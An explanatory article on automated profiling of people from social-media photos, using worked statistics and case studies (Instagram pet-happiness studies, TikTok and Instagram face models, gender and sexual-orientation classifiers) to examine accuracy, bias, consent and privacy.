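# Inferring personal traits and wellbeing from social-media photos: privacy, consent and the ethics of psychological profiling

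## What it means to profile people from their photos

Profiling is the use of automated analysis of a person's data to assign them traits, states or predictions. From photos on a social network such as Instagram, software can guess someone's age and gender, whether they own a pet, how happy they are and whether they are depressed, usually without their knowledge. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), Britain's version of the EU's main privacy law, similarly defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, personal preferences or behaviour.

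### Stated, seen and inferred

An invented account has sixty photos from the past year. About a dozen show the same brown dog, mostly on a sofa, and one caption reads "Biscuit is four today". About twenty others are selfies, and the person is smiling in most of them. The profile doesn't give the person's age or gender, or any hint of their mood.

The account holder has stated little here beyond a dog's name and age. A viewer can also see the dog, the sofa, a face and a smile. Software that processes all sixty photos might return the record "dog owner, woman, in her thirties, happy, not depressed", none of which is in the caption. Each item is an inferred attribute, meaning a fact or guess about a person that they did not state and that software derived from other data. This includes "not depressed", because a program that sorts everyone into two groups also labels the people it does not flag.

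A person scrolling through the account would probably guess "dog owner" too, and that would also be an inference. A trait is seen, rather than inferred, only if someone could settle the matter by pointing at the picture. The photos show a dog, but they can't show who owns it, because it might belong to a sister who lives nearby. In *The Effect of Pets on Happiness*, an early study of Instagram users, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2016) assumed the animal was someone else's if all of a user's pet photos fell within a single week. This rule is sensible, but it still produces a guess about ownership.

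The European Data Protection Board (2020) drew a similar distinction in *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users*, a consultation draft. It separated data that people provide, data that a service observes and data that a company infers from either. The observed data is mostly behaviour, such as the posts someone likes or the location of their phone. For photos, a more useful middle category is whatever is visible in the picture.

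Software can infer almost nothing about a dog's owner from one photo of the dog, but quite a lot from twelve photos spread over a year. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites several studies in which combining signals across images produced more detailed profiles than single images allow. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SocialPersona*, gave AI models the timelines of 171 ordinary users, with text, images and dates, and compared the models' guesses about each person's interests with 2,597 preference tags that people had verified. The models could identify broad areas of interest, but even with all this material they did worse on specific interests and on recent ones. For the invented account, "likes animals" would therefore be a safer inference than "has just taken up dog agility".

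### How a classifier is trained and tested

Much of this inference relies on classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort new items, such as photos, into categories. To build one that recognises dogs, a researcher collects thousands of photos and has people label each one "dog" or "no dog". A training program then repeatedly compares the classifier's answers with the human labels and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error.

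By the end of training, the classifier gets most of its training photos right, but that is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The usual failure is overfitting, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a model matching its training data so closely that it makes bad predictions on new data. To check for this, the researcher holds back some labelled photos from training, runs the finished classifier on them and counts the mistakes.

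To count mistakes, testers need answers they treat as correct, such as people's own reports. These answers are called ground truth. Google's glossary defines the term first as "Reality", with the caveat that ground truth is "not always completely, well, truthful". This is a small problem for photos of dogs, because two people looking at the same photo will nearly always agree, but a large one for happiness. No rater can tell from a selfie how happy someone is, so a researcher has to ask the person or use a proxy.

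A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured. Google's *Datasets*, a set of lessons for programmers, gives the example of a bicycle magazine subscriber, who probably but not definitely owns a bicycle. Dog photos are a similar proxy for dog ownership. The glossary gives a weaker example, workplace accidents as a proxy for stress, and notes that accidents may rise and fall for many other reasons. A smile also seems a weak proxy for happiness, since people smile for cameras.

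Proxies matter because an excellent test score can measure the wrong thing. A classifier that detects dogs might be right on 99% of held-back photos, but that doesn't show it can identify dog owners. To show that, its makers would have to ask some account holders whether they own a dog.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose now that someone has done that checking. They run a dog-owner classifier on 100 people, of whom 20 really own a dog.

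| | Flagged as owner | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not own a dog | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Four numbers describe this table:

- **Recall** is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the trait whom it correctly leaves unflagged: 70 of 80, or 87.5%.
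- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who really have the trait: 16 of 26, or about 62%.
- **The base rate** is how common the trait is in the group: 20 of 100, or 20%.

The recall, specificity and precision rates match those in a worked example of a medical test in *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on assessing clinical AI models. Doctors call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value" and the base rate "prevalence".

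Anyone who has just received a flag should care about precision, and precision is the number that does not travel. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain that recall and specificity stay roughly stable when a test moves to a new population, while precision changes with the base rate. The relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

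Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and specificity, is used to detect a trait that only 4% of people have. Among 1,000 people, it flags 32 of the 40 who have the trait and 120 of the 960 who do not. Precision falls from 62% to 21%, so about four flags in five are wrong, even though the classifier has not changed.

The effect can be far larger. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat a calculation by Germany's public health institute for rapid Covid tests with 80% recall and 98% specificity. Precision was 2.0% when 5 in every 10,000 people were infected, and 81.6% when 1,000 were. They also gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than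 the students. One common mistake is to confuse recall with precision. Readers could easily make this mistake with a headline saying that software "detects 80% of depressed users", which does not mean that 80% of the users it flags are depressed.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is not enough to judge a classifier. In the 4% example, the classifier labels 872 of 1,000 people correctly. A program that flagged nobody would label 960 correctly but find none of the 40 people it was meant to identify.

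With many classifiers, recall and specificity also depend on a threshold that a person chooses, above which a score becomes a flag. Monaghan and colleagues show the trade-off with a prostate cancer test, where raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.15 increased specificity from 16% to 57% but reduced recall from 98% to 72%. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether missed cases or false flags are worse, and the people who receive the flags rarely get a say.

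### Why profiling scales

Labelling the data and training the model are the expensive parts of building a classifier, but they are done only once. After that, profiling another person takes only a little computing time, and nobody has to invite them, interview them or persuade them to fill in a questionnaire. Wu and colleagues counted this as an advantage because surveys are slow and costly, respondents may not answer awkward questions honestly, and social media lets a researcher watch users in a "natural, undisturbed state". This helps the research because the users do not know they are being watched.

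Vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that answer questions about images and text, remove even the need to build a classifier for each trait. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V processed the study's whole set of images for $12 in five minutes, about 117 times cheaper and 480 times faster than human labellers. The paper concludes that online photos had been partly private mainly because human labelling scaled so badly. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, likewise notes that profiling from unstructured data used to take too much expertise and effort to do on a large scale.

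The number of mistakes grows with the number of people profiled. At the specificity in the table above, profiling one million people who lack the trait would wrongly flag 125,000 of them.

### Group results and individual labels

"Pet owners smile more in their photos" describes a group, while "This user is depressed" labels an individual. The group result seems much milder because it names nobody, and a reader could easily assume that the researchers never looked at anyone in particular.

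Researchers who compare groups usually label each person first, either themselves or with software. In *The Effect of Pets on Happiness*, a larger follow-up to the study by Wu and colleagues, Peng, Chi and Luo (2017) assigned each user a set of labels, including pet owner or not, gender, partner or no partner, and an average smile score. They then averaged the smile scores within each group and compared the groups. A published chart comparing two groups is therefore based on a file with one row per person, and anyone who holds that file, or can run the same software on the photos, can get the individual labels too.

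Findings about groups can also tolerate more classification errors than labels on individuals. Suppose that, among the 100 people in the earlier example, dog owners score 10 points higher on smiling than everyone else. About 62% of the flagged group and 5% of the unflagged group own dogs, so if the classifier's errors are unrelated to smiling, the measured gap will be about 5.6 points. This is smaller than the true gap, but a researcher with data on thousands of users would easily detect it. However, 10 of the 26 flagged people still do not own a dog, so a sound group result is not evidence that the label on any one person is reliable.

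*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that classifier errors can create false differences as well as blur real ones. Its example is Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it was more likely to mislabel comments as toxic if they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the researchers analysed the classifier's labels, but this relationship disappeared when they used human labels for the same comments.

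The same could happen with photos. If a smile detector gave women higher scores than men for the same expression, and more of the pet owners in the sample were women, pet owners would score as happier even if pets had no effect on happiness.

Reporting recall and precision does not solve this, because neither measures whether the errors correlate with the thing under study. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend checking a sample by hand and using it to correct the statistics. In their simulations, this could give sound results even with fairly poor classifiers. Of the 48 text-classification studies they reviewed, 85% reported figures such as recall or precision, but only one corrected for the errors.

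### Who does the profiling, and to whom

Researchers are the most visible profilers because they publish. They mostly want group results, and the individual labels are a by-product. Platforms are in a stronger position because they hold the photos, a record of what each user watches and likes, and often data from other websites. Advertisers and political campaigns pay to reach certain kinds of people, and data brokers combine information from many sources and sell it. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), a study of inference from everyday personal videos, adds app providers to the list and describes such companies as "semi-trusted".

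Other third parties have no relationship with the user. An employer screening applicants or a criminal choosing a target wants a label for one person, which is less reliable than a group average. In *Through Their Eyes* (2025), interviews with 17 people in China about AI inference from the videos they post, participants feared that strangers would identify them and publish their private details, and that inaccurate automated judgements would harm them.

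Profiling affects the person who posts the photos and also bystanders, people who appear in someone else's photo or whom a viewer can infer from it. Peng and colleagues' method relied on bystanders. Their software estimated the ages of other faces that recurred in a user's timeline and used those ages to guess whether the user had a partner or a child. On the invented account, a man who appears in nine of the sixty photos could be labelled "partner". A photo of a birthday cake with a name and the number 6 on it reveals a child who isn't in the picture.

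Some people profiled from photos have never posted anything. The European Data Protection Board notes that social networks also hold personal data and profiling information about people who have not registered, sometimes called "shadow profiles". An account holder who dislikes being profiled can delete their photos, but someone who appears in another person's photos cannot delete them and may not know they exist.

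## Pets and happiness: how two studies profiled Instagram users

Two teams at the University of Rochester analysed Instagram photos, rather than surveying people, to try to find out whether pets make people happier. In 2016, Wu and colleagues studied 2,905 users and about 300,000 images. Peng, Chi and Luo later started with about 20,000 users and 2 million posts, and kept 10,536 of those users for their analysis. The software is long out of date, but both teams described their rules in enough detail for a reader to trace the steps from a user's hashtag to a happiness score.

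### From a hashtag to a profile

Peng, Chi and Luo looked for likely pet owners on Instagram under the hashtags #mydog, #mycat and four similar tags, and for people without pets under #selfies, #me and #life. They downloaded up to 100 posts from each person's timeline and dropped anyone with fewer than 25 posts or fewer than five faces.

Next they built a pet classifier. They took Inception v3, an image-recognition model that Google had already trained, and retrained only its last layer on 6,000 Instagram photos that they had labelled "dog", "cat" or "others". This took about ten hours on one graphics chip. They tested the classifier on 1,500 new photos of each kind, and it correctly labelled 99.0% of the dogs, 96.4% of the cats and 98.5% of the other photos.

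The researchers analyzed the people in the photos with Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. It detected each face, estimated the person's age, gender and race, scored their smile, and grouped pictures of the same person. The researchers then applied a few simple rules to counts of these faces to infer facts about a user's life.

| Label | Rule | A case the rule would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
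| Pet owner | The person posted under a pet tag, and the classifier finds the same kind of animal in more than one week | Someone who tags a neighbour's cat #mycat and feeds it every summer |
| The user | The face that appears most often in the timeline | A mother who mostly posts photos of her baby |
| Has a partner | Another frequent face appears in more than one week, and the two ages are less than five years apart | Two sisters who share a flat |
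| Has a child | The user is over 18, another frequent face appears in more than one week, and the two ages are more than 18 years apart | A 25-year-old who often posts photos with her father |

For the mother in the second row, the software would mistake the baby for the account holder and report the baby's happiness score as hers. The last row looks like an oversight, because the rule as written doesn't require the other person to be the younger one, though the team may have checked this in their code.

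Peng, Chi and Luo admit that a close friend could be mistaken for a partner, and a fan who keeps posting pictures of a child star for a parent. They expected such cases to be rare and the overall trends to hold despite them. But the ages are also estimates. Wu and colleagues printed a sample of Face++ output that gives an age as "29 +/- 5", a margin of error as wide as the whole age window for a partner.

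On the invented account with the dog called Biscuit, the man who appears in nine photos would be labelled a partner if Face++ estimated his age to be within five years of the account holder's, whether he was her husband or her brother. A husband twelve years older would get no label, because the age gap is too wide for the partner rule and too narrow for the child rule.

These rules labelled 6,119 of the 10,536 users as cat or dog owners, 4,546 as having a partner and 1,281 as having a child. The researchers tested their classifier on photos but did not ask users whether these labels were correct.

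### How small errors add up

An accuracy of 98.5% on photos without pets is excellent for a single photo, but errors can add up across a profile. The pet-owner rule checks up to 100 photos and labels a user a pet owner if it detects the same animal in two different weeks.

Suppose a person has no pet and posts 100 photos, none of which shows an animal. The classifier misreads 1.5% of such photos. Assume that it mistakes half of these for cats and half for dogs, so that each photo has a 0.75% chance of becoming a "cat" and the same chance of becoming a "dog". Assume too that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more likely, and that they fall in different weeks. The person then escapes the rule in three ways:

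- The classifier makes no mistakes: 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%.
- It makes exactly one: 100 × 0.015 × 0.985⁹⁹, or about 34%.
- It makes exactly two, one "cat" and one "dog": 100 × 99 × 0.0075² × 0.985⁹⁸, or about 13%.

These add up to about 68%. In the other 32% of cases, the classifier wrongly detects the same animal at least twice, so the timeline is counted as a pet owner's. The classifier's specificity is therefore 98.5% for photos but about 68% for people.

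If all 100 photos came from a single month, more of the errors would fall in the same week, and the share of people with a wrong label would drop from about a third to about 26%. The assumption that errors are independent is shakier. Someone who owns a furry cushion may have it misread repeatedly, while most other people have no misread photos. Clustering like this would leave fewer people with a wrong label, so the true share could be well below a third.

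Peng, Chi and Luo had some protection against classifier errors, because they counted people as owners only if they had posted under a pet tag. Their one-week rule was meant to exclude visitors who post a single photo of a friend's dog. But if a visitor used a pet tag, the rule would fail whenever the classifier misread at least one of their other 99 photos as a dog, which has about a 53% chance of happening.

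Wu and colleagues had no such protection, since they used only a classifier and users' timelines to separate owners from non-owners. Their classifier was better on photos without pets, mistaking 0.4% for cats and 0.6% for dogs. On the same assumptions, about 18% of pet-free timelines of 100 photos would still be labelled as owners', or about 12% if a photo classified as the other species disqualified a user, which is one way to read their rule. They labelled 33.8% of their users as pet owners. If their software also caught every real owner, between a quarter and two-fifths of the users it labelled as owners would have no pet.

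A stricter rule would have been easy to apply. If the same animal had to appear in four different weeks, only about 1.4% of pet-free timelines would pass in the first example, but the rule would miss owners who rarely post their pets. Neither team reports trying different cut-offs.

### What the smiles and captions showed

Face++ gives each face a smile score from 0 to 100, which expresses how confident the software is that the person is smiling. Peng, Chi and Luo defined a user's happiness as the average of these scores over all photos of the user's face:

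happiness = (sum of the user's smile scores) ÷ (number of photos of the user's face)

Someone whose three photos scored 90, 60 and 3 therefore has a happiness score of 51. Smiles in posted photos may not be a good measure of happiness. The team also scored captions with VADER, a program that looks up words, slang and emoticons in a dictionary of emotional language and returns a number from -1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

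| Comparison | Smile score (0 to 100) | Caption score (-1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog owners minus non-owners | 12.6 | 0.038 |
| Cat owners minus non-owners | 9.3 | 0.013 |
| Women minus men, pet owners | 11.6 | no significant difference |
| Women minus men, non-owners | 11.5 | no significant difference |
| Partner minus no partner, pet owners | 3.5 | no significant difference |
| Partner minus no partner, non-owners | 6.8 | 0.01 |
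| Child minus no child, pet owners | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Child minus no child, non-owners | 9.1 | 0.017 |

Dog and cat owners together scored 10.9 points higher on smiles than non-owners. Peng, Chi and Luo give the same figure for captions, which must be an error, because caption scores run from -1 to 1 and can't differ by more than 2.

The gaps in caption scores are tiny. Dog owners' lead over non-owners covers about 13% of the smile scale but only 2% of the caption scale, and cat owners' lead in captions covers less than 1%. All of these gaps are statistically significant, but with more than 10,000 users even a trivial difference would be. Comparing gaps to the full scale is a crude measure, because most people's average caption scores probably fall within a narrow range. Still, the captions alone hardly support the claim that pets make people happy.

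The gender results cast more doubt on the smile score as a measure of happiness. Women outscored men by about as much as pet owners outscored everyone else, yet women's captions were no more cheerful than men's. It seems more likely that women just smile more in photos. Peng, Chi and Luo also compared races, as guessed by Face++, and found that Asian users scored about three points lower than white users. They presented this as a difference in happiness too.

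Gender does not explain the gap between pet owners and non-owners, because the gap appears within each gender. Gender could explain it only if nearly all the owners were women and nearly all the non-owners were men. The problem with the comparison is how the team found the two groups.

### Two groups that differed from the start

People who post under #mydog probably run different kinds of account from people who post under #selfies, with more photos of walks, family and home life and fewer carefully posed faces. Many people don't smile in posed selfies. Since Peng, Chi and Luo scored up to 100 posts per person, that habit would lower the non-owner group's average happiness score whether or not pets affect happiness.

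The choice of tag changes who ends up in a sample. In *Dawn of the Selfie Era*, Souza, de Las Casas and colleagues (2015) compared Instagram photos gathered in different ways. People in photos with indirect selfie tags such as #me had a median age of 20 and were 69% female, compared with 21 and 59% in photos where software had simply detected a face. The first set averaged 0.76 faces per photo and the second 1.75. Souza and colleagues did not consider these differences prominent, and they didn't measure pet owners, but the samples were meant to capture much the same thing.

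*Sleep-deprived Fatigue Pattern Analysis using Large-Scale Selfies from Social Media* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2018), from the same Rochester group, estimated how tired people looked and found its users through tags that included #selfie, #me, #happy and #smile. If the pet study had drawn its non-owners from #happy and #smile, the pet effect might well have shrunk or disappeared, which makes the result weak evidence about pets.

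Wu and colleagues had avoided this problem. They started from random posts, kept users with at least three selfies, and then divided them into owners and non-owners, so both groups came from the same pool. They found a weaker effect. Owners were less likely to have very low smile scores and more likely to have fairly high ones, and the difference was clear among men but less apparent among women. They concluded, with some surprise, that men were "more sensitive to pet effect". The later study, in which more than two-thirds of the users were women, reported a large gap for both genders. Its worse comparison group plausibly explains its larger effect.

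Even a perfect comparison at a single point in time could not show that pets cause happiness, because happier people may be more likely to get a dog, and so may people with a garden, a partner or more money. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they know about them, but Peng, Chi and Luo only split owners and non-owners by one trait at a time.

Surveys that ask people directly mostly find a much weaker link between pets and happiness. *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (Marti, Hediger and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,328 people in a representative Swiss survey. After adjusting for age, gender, income and similar factors, it found no difference between owners and non-owners in life satisfaction, loneliness or psychological wellbeing. However, the measures were limited. Life satisfaction, for example, was measured with one question about how meaningless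 people felt their actions were. A 2025 national study in Japan, *Associations Between Pet Type (Co-Walkable, Indoor-Only, and Ornamental Pets) and Well-Being*, found no link between wellbeing and indoor pets such as cats. Owners of dogs and other walkable pets scored lower in some areas, including income and jobs.

American data contradict the Instagram ranking more directly. According to The Washington Post's *Key to happiness?* (2019), a little over 30% of both pet owners and people without pets called themselves very happy in the 2018 General Social Survey, a long-running national poll. Dog owners were about twice as likely as cat owners to say so. Cat owners were less happy than people without pets, whereas Peng, Chi and Luo had ranked them well above that group.

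Better designs follow the same people over time, comparing them before and after they get a pet. In *Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being*, Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,783 Hungarians three times during 2020, and 65 of their households acquired a pet in that period. The new owners were more cheerful shortly afterwards, but the gain did not last, and those who got a dog became less calm and less active. The study can't settle much, because the group of new owners was small and the data came from a pandemic year.

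The one strong result on the other side comes from *The value of pets* (Gmeiner and Gschwandtner, 2025), which estimates that having a pet raises life satisfaction by 3 to 4 points on a scale of 1 to 7, a gain it values at up to £70,000 a year. To test whether pets cause the increase, the study used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the chance of having a pet but should not affect happiness in any other way. The factor was whether neighbours ask someone to keep an eye on their property while they travel. An effect this large is hard to believe. If pets raised life satisfaction by half the scale or more, owners should be visibly happier in ordinary surveys, unless very unhappy people are the ones who get pets. A trusting relationship with neighbours may also make people happier in itself, although the study controls for how well people got on with their neighbours at the start.

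The photo method has spread to marketing. In May 2022, for *Where do the happiest pet owners in the world live?*, the British pet insurer Petplan used Microsoft's face software to score photos tagged #selfie and photos with tags such as #dogowner. It announced that pet owners in Belgium were 172.8% happier than the average person there. The maximum score is 100, so the average Belgian selfie can't have scored above 37. The figure makes more sense as a comparison of two styles of photo than as a measure of how happy Belgians are.

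Facebook has also sorted its own users by their pets. *Cat People, Dog People* (Adamic, Burke and colleagues, 2016) used object recognition on the photos of about 160,000 Americans and compared cat people with dog people on relationship status, friends and tastes. Cat people were more likely to be single (30% against 24%), and they were also disproportionately likely to mark their status updates as "happy" or "loved". On Instagram, dog owners had the happier faces, so the two proxies for happiness ranked the groups in opposite order.

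### The people in the data

Neither pet study mentions consent or review by an ethics board. The studies may still have been reviewed, and there is a separate literature on the rules and expectations that determine whether the researchers needed permission. But the users almost certainly didn't know they were being studied. In the Hungarian study, by contrast, Mokos and colleagues state that a university ethics board approved the work and that every participant gave informed consent. To avoid biasing the answers, they called the survey a "Coronavirus study" and left pets out of the introduction, so participants knew they were in a study but not what the researchers would look for.

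In the fatigue study, Peng and colleagues say they could not check their predictions with the users because contacting them was "not feasible". Instead, they compared photos tagged #insomnia or #nosleep with photos tagged #goodsleep. Collecting photos without contacting users made the data easy to collect, but it also ruled out the best way to check whether the labels were right.

The same paper charts one user's average tiredness on each day of the week and describes the user as a 41-year-old white woman. It does not name her, and her age, gender and race are the software's guesses. But this is still a profile of one person in a paper about trends among thousands.

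Both research teams proposed taking this work further. Wu and colleagues suggested tracking users' emotional state over time and applying the method to underage smoking and diet. Peng, Chi and Luo proposed adding education and job records from LinkedIn and building a tool to "monitor individual happiness to detect risk such as depressions" so that someone could intervene early. A depression alert would apply to one person rather than a group. The tool would use the same averaged smile scores, which had rated women far happier than men. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that checked a similar smile measure against people's own reports of happiness, but neither pet study checked its scores against reports from its own users.

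Peng, Chi and Luo also announced the release of about 700,000 analysed faces from social media posts to help other researchers who work on faces. Each face came with an estimated age, gender and race and the positions of its facial features. They had started with about 20,000 users, so the collection must include many friends, relatives and passers-by. It probably also includes children, since the method was designed to find them. The paper includes nothing about removing faces on request.

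It is unclear whether anyone can still download the dataset. The paper links to a GitHub page, and no other public copy is easy to find. The article appeared in June 2018, and the abstract in the journal's record still mentions the release.

Taking the page down would not necessarily have stopped people from using the data. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that two larger image collections, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets after their creators withdrew them, and that researchers used withdrawn sets hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions. A person who deleted their Instagram account in 2018 could still be in someone's copy of the 700,000 faces, labelled with a guessed age and race.

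## Gender and other traits inferred from faces

Face++ assigned each of the 700,000 faces one of two genders. Gender is harder to infer than it looks, because a face doesn't show everything the word covers. It seems like the easiest inference in either pet study because most people can guess a stranger's gender from a photo.

### What the label refers to

A gender classifier takes a photo of a face and returns "male" or "female", often with a confidence score. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes the usual steps. The software finds the face and crops the photo around it, corrects for angle and lighting, turns the face into measurements such as the positions of key points, and matches these to patterns from labelled training photos.

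Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that the two labels blur sex, gender identity and gender expression. Sex concerns the body, including chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or, for non-binary people, something outside those two. Gender expression is how someone presents themselves, for example through make-up, hair and clothes. A photo shows expression and a few bodily features that correlate with sex, such as jaw shape, but not identity. Companies that sell these tools typically don't document whether they mean sex or identity.

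Suppose the owner of Biscuit, the dog on the invented account, is non-binary. Their friends know, but the owner has never mentioned it on Instagram, and has long hair and wears make-up in most of the selfies. The software labels them "woman". More training photos wouldn't fix this, because the software has no non-binary label and nothing in the pictures shows that the owner is non-binary.

Software that infers gender from faces has a correct label for a trans man, meaning a man whom others classed as female at birth, but is fairly likely to miss it. Quaresmini and Zanotti reprint results from a 2019 test of services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photos posted under gender hashtags. On average, the services correctly labelled 98.3% of the #woman photos and 97.6% of the #man photos, but only 87.3% of the #transwoman photos and 70.5% of the #transman photos. Amazon's service correctly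 labelled 61.7% of the #transman photos.

Adding "nonbinary" as a third gender label doesn't help much. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model with that option used it for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. The people were all AI-generated, so they had no gender identity for the model to get wrong. But the result suggests that the model associates "nonbinary" with a rare kind of look, which many non-binary people don't have and some other people do.

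### How often the label is right

Wu and colleagues tested Face++ on 1,000 random Instagram selfies and reported 93% precision and 94% recall for gender. They don't say how they determined each person's actual gender. Instagram didn't require users to state it, so someone probably judged it by looking at the selfies. In that case, the figures measure how often the software agrees with a human viewer, and the test would count it as a success when both misjudged a person's gender in the same way.

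*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that all the models it covers agreed with human annotators on what it calls "perceived gender" more than 94% of the time.

A better test compares the label with what people report about themselves. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), labels from Face++ matched self-reports for 96% of participants. That is a good result, but a classifier can be accurate on average and still fail completely on a small group. If 1% of users were non-binary, a classifier with two labels could mislabel all of them and still be 99% accurate.

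*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of these tools, found that averages hid much higher error rates for some groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers, including Face++, on faces sorted by gender and skin tone. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Most of the users Wu and colleagues studied were white, according to Face++'s own labels, so their 93% figure is weak evidence of how well the software would work on anyone else.

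According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up study found that the vendors audited in *Gender Shades* had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Other researchers found similar disparities in face recognition, age estimation and emotion recognition. The error rates in *Gender Shades* are therefore a poor guide to how often current gender classifiers fail, but its findings are still a reason to ask for results by group.

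*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) includes a test of software that rates whether faces are attractive. The software was wrong about 22.7% of female faces and 9.3% of male ones, and about 24% of middle-aged faces and 8% of young ones, with no significant difference by race. It does not classify gender, and attractiveness is subjective, so it is hard to say what counts as an error. But a tool can pass a check on race and fail one on age, so auditing a single trait isn't enough.

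### Inside TikTok and Instagram

Outsiders can usually test only the services that companies sell, but a team led from the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested the models inside two phone apps. For *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) took Android phones they fully controlled and installed a modified operating system that logged the functions each app called. They then searched the logs for numbers between 0 and 1, which are often probabilities. They fed the models pictures and recorded the outputs, without copying the models themselves.

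TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open, even if the user had not chosen a filter. For each face, it produced a bounding box, an estimated age and a number called "boy_prob", which the researchers took to be the probability that the person was male. The app saved these results in an encrypted file on the phone.

To test the model, the researchers put a phone in front of a screen in a dark room and showed it photos from FairFace, a public collection labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. The test ran for two weeks and produced results for 44,903 photos.

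- The model overestimated the ages of children. Its median estimate for babies and toddlers up to the age of two was 13, which is also TikTok's minimum age for opening an account.
- It could barely tell boys from girls among the youngest children, which is unsurprising, and it was unsure again with the oldest people.
- Its gender scores were least certain for Black people, both male and female.

The researchers excluded any photo in which TikTok found no face or more than one. If the app overlooks some groups' faces more often than others', this test would not have detected it.

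"Boy_prob" is also poorly suited to describing Biscuit's owner. A score of 0.5 means that the model rates male and female as equally likely, not that the person is neither. In a follow-up study, *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed the real models to 21 social-media users. One of them, the parent of a non-binary child, was angry that TikTok estimated gender at all.

Instagram's model ran when a user picked a photo for a Reel, the app's short-video format, even if they never posted it. It gave the photo 512 scores for concepts such as "beard", "child" and "great_wall_of_china", and the app kept the ten highest for further processing.

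To test this model, the researchers generated artificial faces of men and women from four ethnic groups, with and without features such as glasses. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a photo with the feature than to one without it, where 50% is chance. The model scored the photo with eyeglasses higher 94% of the time for white men and 78% of the time for Asian women. For beards, the figures were 82% for white men and 68% for Asian men.

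They also replaced every background with plain grey and looked for concepts that still scored higher for one group. "Great_wall_of_china" scored highest for Asian women and "nudity" for white men. None of the pictures showed a wall, so the model was responding to the faces. A score meant to describe the scenery can therefore act as a proxy for ethnicity, even if nobody designed it to.

West and colleagues could not find out what either app did with its scores. In a later article in Communications of the ACM, *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, they reported no evidence that TikTok's results left the phone. TikTok's privacy policy did mention inferring users' age and gender. The team also reported that Instagram had since moved to a model with more than 1,500 concepts.

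### Sexual orientation and the dating-site photos

People can roughly judge age from a face, but a more alarming claim is that software can find traits there that people can't see. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then both at Stanford University, published a study of 35,326 photos from a US dating website, all of white people who identified as gay or straight. An off-the-shelf face-recognition program converted each face into a list of numbers, and a second program learned which patterns in those numbers went with each orientation.

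Wang and Kosinski tested whether a classifier could infer sexual orientation from photos of faces. Given one photo each of a gay person and a straight person of the same gender, it picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photos per person, these figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges did little better than chance. Wang and Kosinski thought face shape partly explained the results and linked it to hormones before birth.

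Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, argued that the software was detecting how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than straight women, that gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight men and women, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men. Answers to seven yes/no questions on topics such as make-up, hair length and outdoor work identified the lesbian in 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for the face software.

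They also suspected that straight men take selfies from lower down, an angle that makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. This could produce the "masculine" jaw that Wang and Kosinski had attributed to biology. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) objected more broadly that such studies examine something inherently social without its context.

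In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang reply to critics that their program was designed to recognise the same person across different photos, which pushes it towards fixed features. They got similar results on Facebook photos. The outline of the face alone was enough to predict sexual orientation with over 70% accuracy among men and over 60% among women, and two other teams have replicated the study. Kosinski and Wang add that even if grooming explains all the results, gay people are no safer, because many grooming choices are unconscious and hard to change.

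The critics' argument about biology is more convincing. The angle of a selfie also changes the outline of a face, and people choose which photos of themselves to put on Facebook. In an older study that the critics cite, human judges tried to tell gay men from straight men using Facebook photos, and their accuracy fell from about 58% to 52% when friends had posted the photos.

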